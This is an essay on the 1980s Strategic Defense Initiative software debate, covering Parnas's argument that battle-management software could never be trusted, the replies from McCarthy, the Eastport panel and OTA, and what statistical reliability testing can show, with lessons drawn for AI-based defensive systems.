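# The SDI software verification debate and what it implies for AI-based defensive systems

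## The 1980s dispute over missile-defense software

President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 as a United States research program to find out whether sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Critics called it "Star Wars". Much of the early argument was about the physics of lasers, rockets and decoys. In the summer of 1985, computer scientists began to argue about the software that would run the battle. The software engineer David Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this software, because nobody could test it realistically before a real attack. Other computer scientists, including members of the Pentagon advisory panel he had just left, thought a sensible design would make the job manageable. The United States never built the system, so its software was never tested in an attack.

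### The shield and its computers

Until 1983, the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. In his address of 23 March, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) instead asked scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete." He conceded that the task might not be finished by the end of the century, and he ordered research without committing to build anything.

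It was never clear how good the shield had to be. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge, denied that it or the President had ever sought a leakproof one, according to *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, traces some of the confusion over the software to this point. Parnas took the phrase "impotent and obsolete" literally, while Danny Cohen, who chaired the advisory panel, counted any progress toward missile defense as a major accomplishment. The two camps were often discussing different systems, and software that must stop nearly everything is much harder to build than software that must only disrupt an attacker's plans.

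Cohen's panel became known as the Eastport Study Group, and its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes the physical problem. An intercontinental missile flies in three phases. During the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the missile is a large, fragile target, and its engines burn so brightly that sensors can easily find it. It then releases a "bus", a small carrier that sends about ten warheads on separate paths and may scatter decoys among them. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and are hard to tell apart. In the terminal phase, they re-enter the atmosphere, where drag separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but the defender may have as little as 40 seconds left.

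An early hit saves ten or more shots later, but it requires a weapon within reach of the launch. The panel therefore assumed that armed satellites, each with a range of about 2,000 kilometers, would be spread over the whole Earth. Ground-based rockets would handle the terminal phase. The basic plan called for at least one layer of sensors and weapons for each phase.

Much of the official optimism rested on these layers. The student newspaper The Tech reported that at an MIT forum on 21 October 1985, the SDI official James Ionson calculated how many warheads would get through in an attack by 1,400 missiles. If the boost layer stopped 90 percent of the missiles, 140 would get past it, carrying 1,400 warheads. An 80 percent effective layer against the buses would leave 280 warheads, and a 70 percent effective midcourse layer would leave 84. Two final layers, at 80 and 95 percent, would cut that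 to 17 and then to about one. Ionson gave an 85 percent chance that only one warhead would get through. The figure appears to be a mistake, since 5 percent of 17 is 0.85, which is the average number of warheads that get through, not a probability. (If each of the 17 had an independent 5 percent chance, the probability that at most one would get through would be about 79 percent.) The physicist Vera Kistiakowsky, replying at the forum, raised the larger objection that the percentages were purely hypothetical. Multiplying them also assumes that the layers fail independently, which is not true of layers controlled by the same faulty software.

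According to Adams, the software would have had to handle thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within about half an hour. In the *New York Times* report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, Mohr (1985) listed the computers' duties: detect and count the launches, separate decoys from warheads, calculate trajectories, aim the weapons, judge which shots had hit, and aim again. Engineers use the term battle management for the software at the center of this work, which turns sensor data into decisions about which weapon attacks which target, and when. People could set the policy beforehand, but they could not make thousands of such decisions in the time available and would have almost no chance to correct an error.

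### From the Fletcher report to the report for Congress

The Pentagon knew early that the software would be hard. In 1983 a team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied the technologies for missile defense and devoted a volume of its report to battle management, communications and data processing. According to Adams, the team concluded that the software would be more complex and difficult than any produced by earlier civil or military projects. It estimated 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later put the figure at more than four times that. The team also warned against designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards. In her history of these disputes, Rebecca Slayton found that software was the main computing worry from the first official studies onward, a point that Cimbala (2014) highlights in a review of the book. The program's managers therefore already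 knew about the problem when critics raised it in 1985, and the two sides disagreed about whether it could be solved.

To look for one, SDIO set up the Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management and asked nine scientists to serve on it for $1,000 a day. They included Cohen, of the University of Southern California; Charles Seitz, of the California Institute of Technology; and Parnas, then a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada.

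Parnas was hard to dismiss as a critic. He held secret clearances, had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, and told Mohr that he had no objection to weapons work in general. He attended the panel's first meeting, thought the problem over, and resigned on 28 June 1985. He told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it." With his resignation letter he sent eight short essays on why the software would not be trustworthy, which appeared that December in a leading computing journal as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

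In SDIO's first reply, James Offutt, the naval officer to whom Parnas had addressed the letter, conceded it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable enough. But he said SDIO had hired the panel to find better ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Parnas had predicted that other experts would disagree with him, and remarked that many researchers saw the program as a "pot of gold". That may have been true, but it has no bearing on whether their arguments were sound.

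Others shared his doubts, and at least one had published them earlier. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls writing an article for the June 1985 *Atlantic* that he believes was the first in a popular magazine to explain SDI's software problem. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Lin, 1985), published in *Scientific American* that December, said that reliable software for such a defense might be impossible.

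Later in 1985, the two sides met at MIT to debate the question "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility sponsored the debate. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces this group back to 1981, when researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started a mailing list about the danger of computer-aided nuclear war. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that the software was not feasible. Although the sponsor was not neutral, it included two members of the SDIO panel, Seitz and Cohen, to argue the other side.

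Michael Dertouzos, the moderator, opened by outlining the planned system and mentioned that it would keep "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Some of the audience laughed. Computers spread across many satellites need time to agree on one picture, as Bowyer (2002) had to explain to later students in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, and the defense would lack that time. Bowyer's *Video Review* gives the order of the arguments that followed. Parnas argued that nobody could know the system would work when needed. Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a task whose requirements are unknowable in advance. Seitz answered that feasibility depended on the architecture, the way designers divide a system into parts, and sketched a hierarchical one. Cohen suggested that the software's size might even be an asset. He cited the space shuttle as a success for large and complex software,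 and Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch, but no president can ask Moscow to postpone a war.

Bowyer, who built a university course around the recording, summarized the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and thought no one had refuted Parnas's technical argument. His summary is a little unfair to Seitz because the panel did address testing, whether or not its answer works. It proposed choosing an architecture that would let engineers infer the performance of the whole system from its small parts.

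The panel finished its report in December 1985, after 17 days of meetings over the summer. Its members concluded that the technology of the next several years would be adequate for the computing and the software, but they also called battle management "the paramount strategic defense problem." They thanked Parnas, among others. Caulkins (1985) recorded in *SDI Debate at Stanford* that Parnas spoke publicly again on 19 December, at a Stanford debate whose panelists included the physicist Richard Garwin.

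Congress instructed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in the spending law for fiscal 1986, to study whether SDI was feasible and to analyze the software in particular. OTA put both Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel. It delivered a classified report in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what it could publish. The public version came out in May 1988 without its last three chapters, which dealt with countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself. OTA's conclusion was closer to Parnas's view than to the Eastport group's. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war. SDIO officials maintained that the software problems were manageable.

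By the end of the century the program had cost more than $60 billion and produced no operable system, according to the editors' introduction to one printing of Reagan's 1983 *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*.

### Why computer scientists got a hearing

Computer specialists had given similar warnings in the late 1960s, during the U.S. debate over an earlier anti-missile system, but opponents had easily dismissed them as pessimists. In *Who Speaks for Science?*, Kanakia reports a talk in which Slayton compared the two episodes. By the 1980s, she argued, computing had gained the standing of a science. Its practitioners could use mathematical models to analyze complex systems they had not worked on themselves, and the Defense Department had begun to put them on its expert panels. Parnas's place on one of these panels allowed him to make front-page news by resigning.

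Slayton's *Arguments that Count* gives a longer version of this history. Scientists understood in the 1950s that only fast computers could keep up with intercontinental missiles. But the government's elite advisers had no method for analyzing the risks of computers, so they used physics to assess what they could, the performance of radars and missiles. They lacked what Slayton calls a "disciplinary repertoire", the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts bring to a new problem. A risk can go unexamined for decades if no profession has a repertoire for it, even when it is obvious to the people who write the programs.

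Her account explains why officials listened to Parnas, but it doesn't show that he was right. Even in the 1980s, officials were slow to accept the argument on its merits. According to Physics World's review of the book, the Reagan administration at first disregarded the software objections and began to consider them only after Parnas resigned.

The new standing did not bring agreement. In *Speaking as scientists*, a paper on the same debate, Slayton found that the physicists reached a measure of consensus around natural laws, while the computer professionals stayed divided between theory and practice. *Disciplining Technopolitics*, another of her papers, adds that physicists analyzed idealized systems, whereas computer experts dealt with complex and faulty ones and persuaded people largely by appealing to common sense. A physicist can calculate how much energy a laser must deliver to burn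 through a missile's skin, and an opponent can check the calculation, but no such formula gives the number of fatal errors in 10 million lines of unwritten code.

### Specifications, tests, proofs and learned models

Parnas objected that the software would not be trustworthy, meaning that people would lack good reason, before using it, to believe that a catastrophic flaw was acceptably unlikely. Engineers have a few ways to establish this, and nearly all begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Adams shows how quickly a simple specification grows. "Shoot down Soviet missiles" would be enough if only Soviet missiles existed. Since others do, the program must tell them apart, and someone must also decide what it should do about a Soviet missile headed for East Germany. A program can follow its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing if the specification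 omits a case.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. It shows how the program behaves under the test conditions. Adams gives the example of a military communications network that passed messages fast enough in routine operation but slowed down badly in an exercise, when its operators connected more regional centers. Realistic testing would run the whole system under the loads, failures and hostile acts of actual use, which for a missile shield means something very close to a nuclear war.

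Trying every input is rarely possible either. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 500 years. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that the program meets its specification for all the inputs the specification covers. The proof rests on assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly and that the model of the program's surroundings is accurate. If the specification leaves out the case of the missile bound for East Germany, the proof does not show that the program handles it correctly.

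A defense that has to recognize threats can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless event. In the midcourse phase, classifying a warhead as a decoy is a miss, and classifying a decoy as a warhead is a false alarm that wastes an interceptor. With the same sensors and method, setting the software to flag objects more readily reduces misses but increases false alarms. An attacker can exploit either error by disguising warheads or adding decoys.

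Parnas's memorandums also rejected artificial intelligence as a solution. The AI proposed for such jobs in 1985 consisted largely of rules that programmers wrote, such as one that counts a plume above a certain brightness for a certain time as a launch. Programmers can read a rule like that, dispute it, and sometimes prove things about it. Most AI today is learned. Its developers choose a mathematical form with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit many examples. The trained model contains no written rule for what counts as a launch. It may recognize launches that no rule-writer would have thought to describe, but its developers usually have no full specification to check it against, and good scores on familiar examples are weak evidence of how it will handle an input that an enemy has designed to be unfamiliar.

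Three kinds of defense that use AI now face adversaries who choose when and how to attack. In cyberdefense, AI systems look for software flaws, help repair them, and detect or block intruders. In DNA-order screening, companies that make DNA to order check each request for sequences that could help a customer build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In automated monitoring, software monitors events too numerous or too fast for people to follow, such as network traffic, missile-warning signals or the actions of other AI systems, and raises an alarm or intervenes.

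## Why Parnas said the software could never be trusted, and the replies

Parnas did not claim that nobody could write the software. He claimed that nobody could know, before the battle, that it would work. Many of the replies in 1985 answered the claim he had not made. Bowyer later reconstructed the argument for his students with three premises and a conclusion. It also needs a fourth premise, which Parnas took from long experience:

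1. Nobody can specify the software with confidence, because what it must do depends on how an intelligent enemy chooses to attack.
2. Nobody can test it realistically, because that would take sensor data from an attack that nobody can foresee.
3. Nobody can repair it during the battle, because the battle is too short.
4. Large programs earn trust only when their builders understand the task and can correct the programs through realistic tests or real use.

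Conclusion: nobody can have good reason, before the first battle, to trust the software.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack because it generalizes from the record of large programs up to 1985, and a new way of establishing trust could overturn it. Parnas argued in some of his essays that program verification and automatic programming would not provide one, while the Eastport group put its hopes in the system's architecture. The number of lines of code is not part of any premise, and Bowyer notes that Parnas explicitly held his argument to be independent of size. The dispute over whether the program would need 10 million lines or 40 million therefore mattered less than it seemed to at the time.

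### Six characteristics of the software

Parnas supported his case with a list of six characteristics of battle-management software.

The software would have to track targets and tell them apart from decoys, though nobody could know for certain before the battle how either would behave. Programmers cannot write such software without assumptions about the enemy's weapons. These assumptions determine how the program recognizes a target, how often it samples the sensor data and what it filters out as noise. Parnas expected subtle but fatal errors if the enemy could change some of the facts on the day of the battle. How much the enemy could change is open to dispute. Critics of SDI often pointed to a "fast-burn" booster that would finish its powered flight in 60 to 100 seconds instead of about five minutes. A policy paper in favor of the program, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), answered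 that the Soviets would need billions of dollars and a very long time to refit their missiles, which would give the United States a chance to respond. That is a fair point about rockets, but it is less reassuring about a new decoy, which an enemy could keep hidden until the attack.

The computers would form a network with the sensors and weapons, and nobody could predict which parts would still work once the enemy began to jam and destroy them. Engineers can write programs that survive the loss of some parts, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. He thought that none of these conditions would hold in a missile battle. Even in peacetime, such precautions can backfire. On the space shuttle, four computers with identical software voted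 on critical calculations while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. OTA described an early launch attempt in which the backup could not synchronize with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight 20 minutes before liftoff.

No realistic test of the system would be possible, at any price, before the country needed it. Parnas compared this with military aircraft, where even a minor software change is tested on the ground and then in the air, under conditions close to battle, and bugs still turn up in combat. Flight tests of the A-7 aircraft software he had worked on cost about $300,000, according to OTA.

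The battle would also last only 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time to correct mistakes in the software. Military programmers often repaired software in the field, and Parnas believed that software becomes reliable only through such repairs. He mentioned the helicopters that carried programmers out to Navy ships, and the debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had housed computers in Vietnam.

The calculations would have hard deadlines, since an aiming solution is useless if it arrives after the missile has moved on. Programmers usually guarantee deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load in advance and building a schedule for it into the program. Nobody could calculate the worst case for SDI, because the load would depend on how much the enemy launched, and the available computing power would depend on how much of the network the enemy had destroyed.

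The last characteristic was that the shield would combine many kinds of sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, and this collection would keep changing for years after deployment. Any change to one part can disrupt the others that exchange data with it, and each round of changes makes the next harder to get right.

Bowyer compared SDI with a chess program, telephone switching, the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet on six properties that complicate design and testing. These included real-time deadlines, sensors working in uncontrolled conditions, and an adversary who tries to fool the system. Only SDI had all six in full. The fighter jet came closest, but pilots fly it many times, and programmers can fix what goes wrong.

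### Errors, and knowing about errors

Both camps expected the software to contain errors. The Eastport group wrote that "all systems of useful complexity contain software errors". Parnas, in a 1987 letter that OTA quotes, called error statistics "excellent diversions". A single error can stop a program that would run despite a thousand harmless ones. He cared whether anyone could find all the serious errors before the system went into use, and know that they had found the last one.

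John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, attacked a different claim. In *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he wrote that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. He was answering critics including Anthony Ralston, whom the journal *Science* had quoted as seeing no valid prospect of anyone writing that many. This is a good objection to Ralston's claim, because nobody had proved such a limit.

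This point does not answer Parnas's argument. When McCarthy repeated it on a Stanford bulletin board, a friend forwarded the message to Parnas, and his reply appeared in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), an online digest. Parnas's position was that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged." He had never made the stronger claim, which is harder to defend, that people could not write and debug such a program.

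Parnas argued that the software could never be trusted because people cannot know that the specification is the right one, and because the mathematical functions that describe a program's behavior are not continuous. Engineers can test most physical things at a few points and infer the rest, because a small change in the load produces a small change in the result. A beam that holds 10 tons and 20 tons will hold 15. In a program, one changed digit in the input can send the calculation down a different path, so success on two inputs proves little about a third between them. There is also no short formula that describes what the program does on all inputs.

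McCarthy wrote again that September without answering either reason. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (McCarthy, 1985), he said he thought that if the physics allowed a good defense, people could write and verify the programs. They would need some computer-checked proofs, many readers for every critical part, and extra effort against the most serious kinds of bugs. This is sensible advice for any critical program. But he had already noted in his July drafts, *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), that verification would require a simulated environment and that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainties in the models of the enemy's weapons. Parnas's complaint was that nobody could check those models before the war.

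Peter Karp, who replied to McCarthy on the Stanford board, described the question more accurately than either McCarthy or Parnas. He wrote that theory did not permit a proof that so complex a program was correct, but also did not show that such a proof was impossible. People with experience of large systems therefore had to judge how likely it was that any feasible effort would make this software reliable enough. On this view, Parnas's "never" went further than his evidence because experience can change, although nearly all of it supported him in 1985.

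Two later replies address Parnas's argument more directly. McCarthy (1987) suggested in a letter that the bugs left in a well-tested program are unlikely to appear during a single attack. This is right for a program in steady use. If a bug appears on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of it appearing in a given half hour is about 1 in 20,000. But a missile shield would spend most of its time with no attack to handle. An attack would expose the software to new conditions, and the enemy would choose many of them, so the rate of bugs in peacetime would be a poor guide to the rate during an attack.

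The New Atlantis later published an essay by a programmer with almost fifty years' experience, who blamed bugs on human choices, arguing that customers get unreliable software because they will not pay for anything better. He guessed that his $200 word processor would have cost closer to $2,000 if its maker had debugged it thoroughly. A government that feared nuclear attack could afford the better version, he argued, and it would stay debugged because software always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. He is probably right that more money and patience would greatly reduce errors. But the designers still would not know what the enemy will do, and their program may respond wrongly every time it meets a decoy they never imagined. He conceded that a totally realistic test was impossible, but argued that deterrence did not require one.

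### OTA's finding and its seven grounds for trust

In Finding 7 of its 1988 report, OTA judged that there might always be unresolvable questions about how dependable the software was, and about how much confidence to place in any estimate of its dependability. OTA defined the "significant probability" of catastrophic failure in the first real war as one "large enough to take seriously". It also said the system might never pass the more realistic peacetime tests, because the Soviets would partly control how often the software had to change, and repairs made after one test could introduce errors that made the system fail the next.

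OTA defined catastrophic failure as a loss of 90 percent or more of expected performance. A system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. OTA admitted that the figure was arbitrary. Parnas preferred a definition without a number, under which the system has failed catastrophically if the United States bases its defense on it and then discovers a major flaw that leaves the country defenseless. Unlike OTA's definition, his depends partly on how far the country relies on the system. If the country kept its own missiles, the system could fail catastrophically under OTA's definition but not under his.

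OTA never attached a number to its "significant probability", and some newspapers took the phrase to mean that failure was likely. OTA's director and the head of SDIO then wrote a joint letter to the press saying that it did not. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* instead described the chances of failure as remote, which is hard to reconcile with a probability large enough to take seriously.

The reasoning behind the finding is more useful than the finding. OTA examined why people trust some complex software and identified seven grounds for that trust.

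Extensive use and abuse is perhaps the most important reason people trust a system. Drivers expect a car to start because it has started hundreds of times before, especially if some of those times were on cold, wet mornings. Simulated use inspires confidence only to the degree that the simulation resembles real use, and OTA remarked that nobody would license a pilot who had flown only a simulator. A predictable environment helps too. Telephone engineers can forecast the calls per hour at a switching center, and the network's designers choose which signals the telephones will send. People also keep using a program that sometimes fails when the failures do little harm, as with a word processor that saves backup copies.

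Stable requirements give developers time to understand the problem. OTA cites the Navy's DD 963 class of destroyers as a cautionary case. A year into the software's development, the buyers added active electronic warfare to the requirements, then removed it a year later. On the first ship's maiden voyage, the commander reported that software deficiencies prevented the ship from performing its function. Developers can also change a little at a time when they start from a well-understood earlier program. NASA's programs for calculating the orientation of unmanned spacecraft run to between 50,000 and 125,000 lines, and they have to work when the satellite needs them. Developers trust each new one because it adapts an earlier program that worked.

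The other two grounds, simple design and disciplined development, concern the inside of the program. If the design is simple, someone can argue convincingly that each requirement is met by some part of the program. Disciplined development controls changes, so that hundreds of people work from the same version and assumptions.

OTA applied the seven grounds to SDI, the telephone network, and Safeguard, an earlier American missile defense system that protected a small area and was never used in battle.

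| Ground for trust | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive use and abuse | Yes | No | No |
| Predictable environment | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap failures | Yes | No | No |
| Stable requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

OTA could not judge SDI's design or development because neither existed yet. The builders had the most control over these two grounds. Excellent engineering could have earned a yes on both, but the five noes would have remained because they resulted from the task and the enemy.

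One of these grounds, that failures do little harm, is not evidence that a program works, but it lets people use the program extensively while they find out. A system that might not survive its first failure can therefore rely on neither harmless failures nor extensive use as grounds for trust. The list omits mathematical proof because OTA thought it impractical for programs of this kind. It records how trust had arisen by 1988, and proof could be added to it. With that qualification, it is a good checklist for any defensive software, including software that developers train rather than write.

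### The telephone network and other systems nobody could fully test

The telephone network was the favorite counterexample. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) wrote that AT&T's switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with 6 to 10 million instructions and an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI. He added that it had "worked well from the moment it was put into operation", though nobody had ever tested it "in battle". The figure of 50 million lines is doubtful, since he had put the same program at about 10 million in one of the July drafts.

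But designers of Bell Laboratories switching systems told Congress, in a letter that OTA quotes, that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the telephone network, despite rigorous tests. The software at that stage had about one error for every thousand lines. At that rate, McCarthy's own figure of 50 million lines would mean about 50,000 errors on the first day. The network survives such errors because engineers can reroute calls around a broken switching center and bring back the old equipment while they repair the new, and because callers can dial again. The example therefore shows that people can build a very large program and come to trust it, which Parnas did not deny, and it illustrates that they do so by repairing the program in use.

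A better counterexample came from Martin Moore, a software analyst who had written most of the central software for Cape Canaveral's range safety system, which destroys missiles that veer toward populated areas. Moore wrote in Neumann's digest that nobody could test the system fully without blowing up a missile for the purpose, yet a miss could kill thousands of people and a false alarm could destroy a space shuttle. He considered the risk of failure acceptably low. If he was right, people can sometimes have good reason to trust critical software without a complete test. But Moore's system faced no enemy who could choose the flight path it handled worst. Rockets go off course for physical reasons that engineers can study beforehand.

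SDIO made a similar reply about weapons, pointing out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete system tests. OTA accepted part of this, since both superpowers based deterrence on nuclear forces that nobody had ever tried in war. Still, neither example matches the shield. A Minuteman flies to a target its owners have chosen, and it can do its job without coordinating with hundreds of other missiles in flight. Aegis does face attackers, but OTA observed that the Navy had not developed it under constraints as severe as SDI's, and that its success was "not yet fully determined". The two examples do show that governments will rely on weapons without proof that they will work, but whether that is reasonable depends on what the weapons are relied on to do.

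### A shield that only has to deter

Some members of the Eastport panel were willing to require much less of the software. The computer scientist Jim Horning spent a day with them in August 1985 and described the discussion in Neumann's digest. By his account, they accepted Parnas's view that the techniques of the time could not produce the software in the Fletcher report, but they treated reliability as one of the things they could adjust to make the problem easier. One suggestion was that the system did not have to work as long as it was a credible deterrent. Another was to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watch it run, but someone objected that this would not test the modes that mattered.

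According to *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a first system that could stop at least 30 percent of incoming warheads. The paper argued that even this partial defense would save millions of lives in a war and make one less likely, because Soviet planners could no longer count on destroying their targets. OTA saw the logic, since the Soviets could not be certain that the system would fail even though the United States could not be certain that it would work.

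The same risk of software failure can be tolerable in a shield meant to deter a first strike and intolerable in one meant to replace the country's own missiles. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a shield has a 1 in 4 chance of catastrophic failure in OTA's sense, and that the Soviets launch 10,000 warheads. If the shield is meant to stop 3,000 of them, Soviet planners face a 75 percent chance of losing that many, without knowing which ones, and that may well deter them. If it is meant to stop nearly all of them, so that the country can give up its own missiles, there is a 1 in 4 chance that at least 9,000 warheads arrive.

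Parnas (1986) aimed his argument at a shield meant to replace deterrence. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, he called Reagan's goal of eliminating the fear of nuclear weapons laudable, but argued that the country could not abandon deterrence for a shield nobody could trust. The replies do not refute him on that point. His argument is much weaker against a shield that only adds to deterrence, because an enemy's doubt about whether an attack would succeed helps deter the attack.

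Lowering the goal makes the software somewhat easier to build. In the first-phase system that SDIO proposed, the satellites carrying interceptors would be so far apart that each could mostly fire at targets within its reach without checking what its neighbors were doing. But lowering the goal does not supply the missing knowledge. OTA concluded that even for modest goals, the United States could not have high confidence that the software would avoid catastrophic failure, meaning a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. After such a failure, a system designed to stop 30 percent of an attack would stop at most 3 percent.

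Deterrence through doubt also works only if the enemy remains in doubt. OTA made an exception for Soviet planners who were highly confident in a secret countermeasure, such as a bug planted by a saboteur among the programmers. An attacker who can easily probe a defense and try again after each failure has less reason to hesitate than a government risking nuclear retaliation. A builder who is satisfied with a defense that seems credible also has little incentive to find its flaws. Horning expected SDI's managers to sacrifice reliability, because it is less visible before deployment than other qualities and probably the hardest to add afterwards.

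### Parnas's objection to artificial intelligence

Some officials hoped that artificial intelligence would solve the software problem. Major Simon Worden of SDIO told Lin that a human programmer could not write the software, so AI systems would have to write and debug it. But Horning reported that the Eastport panel believed AI, automatic programming and program verification together would not produce a solution.

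Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence." The first was any use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. He respected some of this work but thought each success was specific to its problem and offered little that SDI could use. The second was a way of programming in which researchers asked experts for their rules of thumb and turned the answers into a program. Parnas considered this method dangerous because the experts' rules were inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and programmers extended them by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they found a case the old ones did not handle. The resulting programs were usually poorly understood and hard to predict. He also complained that they gave spectacular demonstrations on a few obvious cases but did not work in general.

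Parts of this do not apply to today's learned models. Training does not depend on experts who can state their rules. The methods are no longer limited to a few obvious cases, since learned models handle a far wider range of inputs than any rule-based program of 1985. Developers can also test a finished model on examples held back from training and estimate how often it goes wrong on inputs of that kind, which a demonstration does not let them do.

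The complaint about trial and error still applies, in a changed form, to trained models. When developers find a case that a model gets wrong, they often add similar cases to the training examples and train it further, much as programmers in 1985 added a rule. A new rule leaves the old ones unchanged, and a programmer can read them to look for conflicts. Further training adjusts numbers throughout the model and may change its answers on inputs it used to handle correctly, so developers have to test those again.

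Parnas's complaint about unpredictable behavior applies more strongly to learned models, because they have no rules to read and tests on held-back examples reveal little about new kinds of input. If SDI's designers had been able to train a model to tell warheads from decoys, they would not have had to describe what a warhead looks like, which would have removed one source of mistakes in the specification. But they would still have needed recordings of the decoys the Soviets meant to use, which the Soviets had good reason to hide until the attack. Defenders who face real attacks every week can at least collect examples of past attacks.

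## What tests of samples and parts can show about a whole system

A defender can replay past attacks as tests, but no collection contains every possible attack. The defender has to reason from tested inputs to untested ones, and often from parts that engineers can test to a whole system that they can't. Both kinds of reasoning can be sound when failures happen by chance, but they become much weaker when an enemy chooses the attack.

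### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Suppose a system fails on an unknown fraction p of its demands, a demand being one occasion on which it has to act. Testers draw demands at random from the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system meets in real use. The system then passes any one test with probability 1 − p, and passes N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A bad system can pass by luck, so the testers pick the worst failure rate p they will tolerate and a small probability α of being fooled, and require (1 − p)ᴺ to be no larger than α. Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free tests they need:

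N = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.001, N is 2,995, so about 3,000 representative tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. At this confidence level, N is close to 3/p for small p, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence to 99 percent adds far fewer tests, for a total of 4,603 at p = 0.001.

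*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case in which engineers could use this formula. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely and could fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, a modest target because the reactor also had a simple backup that used no software. The calculation was valid only if the utility's simulator could produce demands statistically like the real ones and testers could always tell a correct response from a wrong one. The parties agreed that both conditions held.

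Littlewood and Wright showed that if the software fails during the test and engineers fix it, restarting the count from zero can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. Under their rule, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the number of further failure-free demands required from 4,602 to 5,635, while a failure on the last demand lowers it to 2,033. The rule doesn't account for a repair that introduces a new fault.

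They also warned against treating 99 percent confidence as near certainty. There is still a 1 percent chance that the failure rate is worse than 1 in 1,000, and the test does not show how much worse, so it might be 1 in 900 or 1 in 2.

Running many tests doesn't make up for choosing unrepresentative ones. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of Sizewell B, a British reactor whose main protection system had 100,000 lines of code. Its evaluators tested the software intensively, but their tests did not follow the pattern of real demands, so they could not derive a failure rate from the results. Experts had to consider the results together with other evidence, and agreed that the combined evidence supported a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, but not the 1 in 10,000 originally required. Engineers ran statistically representative tests only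 after the regulator licensed the system.

### How far a good record reaches into the future

In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out that a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing, if its assessors know little else about it.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the system faces separate demands and fails each one with probability p. Assessors start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes, they weight each value in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, which makes high failure rates less believable. Averaging the chance of m further successes over these weights gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, that chance is just over one half. To be 99 percent sure of m further successes, the assessors need a record of about 99m successes.

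Assessors who understand how a system works can improve on the even-odds rule, and proof is one way to reduce the testing needed. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that assessors can justify less testing for learned models, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. If they are right, assessors of learned models have to start roughly from the even-odds rule.

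Under this rule, systems that must almost never fail would need impractically long tests. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire service life of all airplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which requires a failure rate of around 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to measure such a rate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and 95 percent confidence would take three times as long. Even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than a century to accumulate a billion hours.

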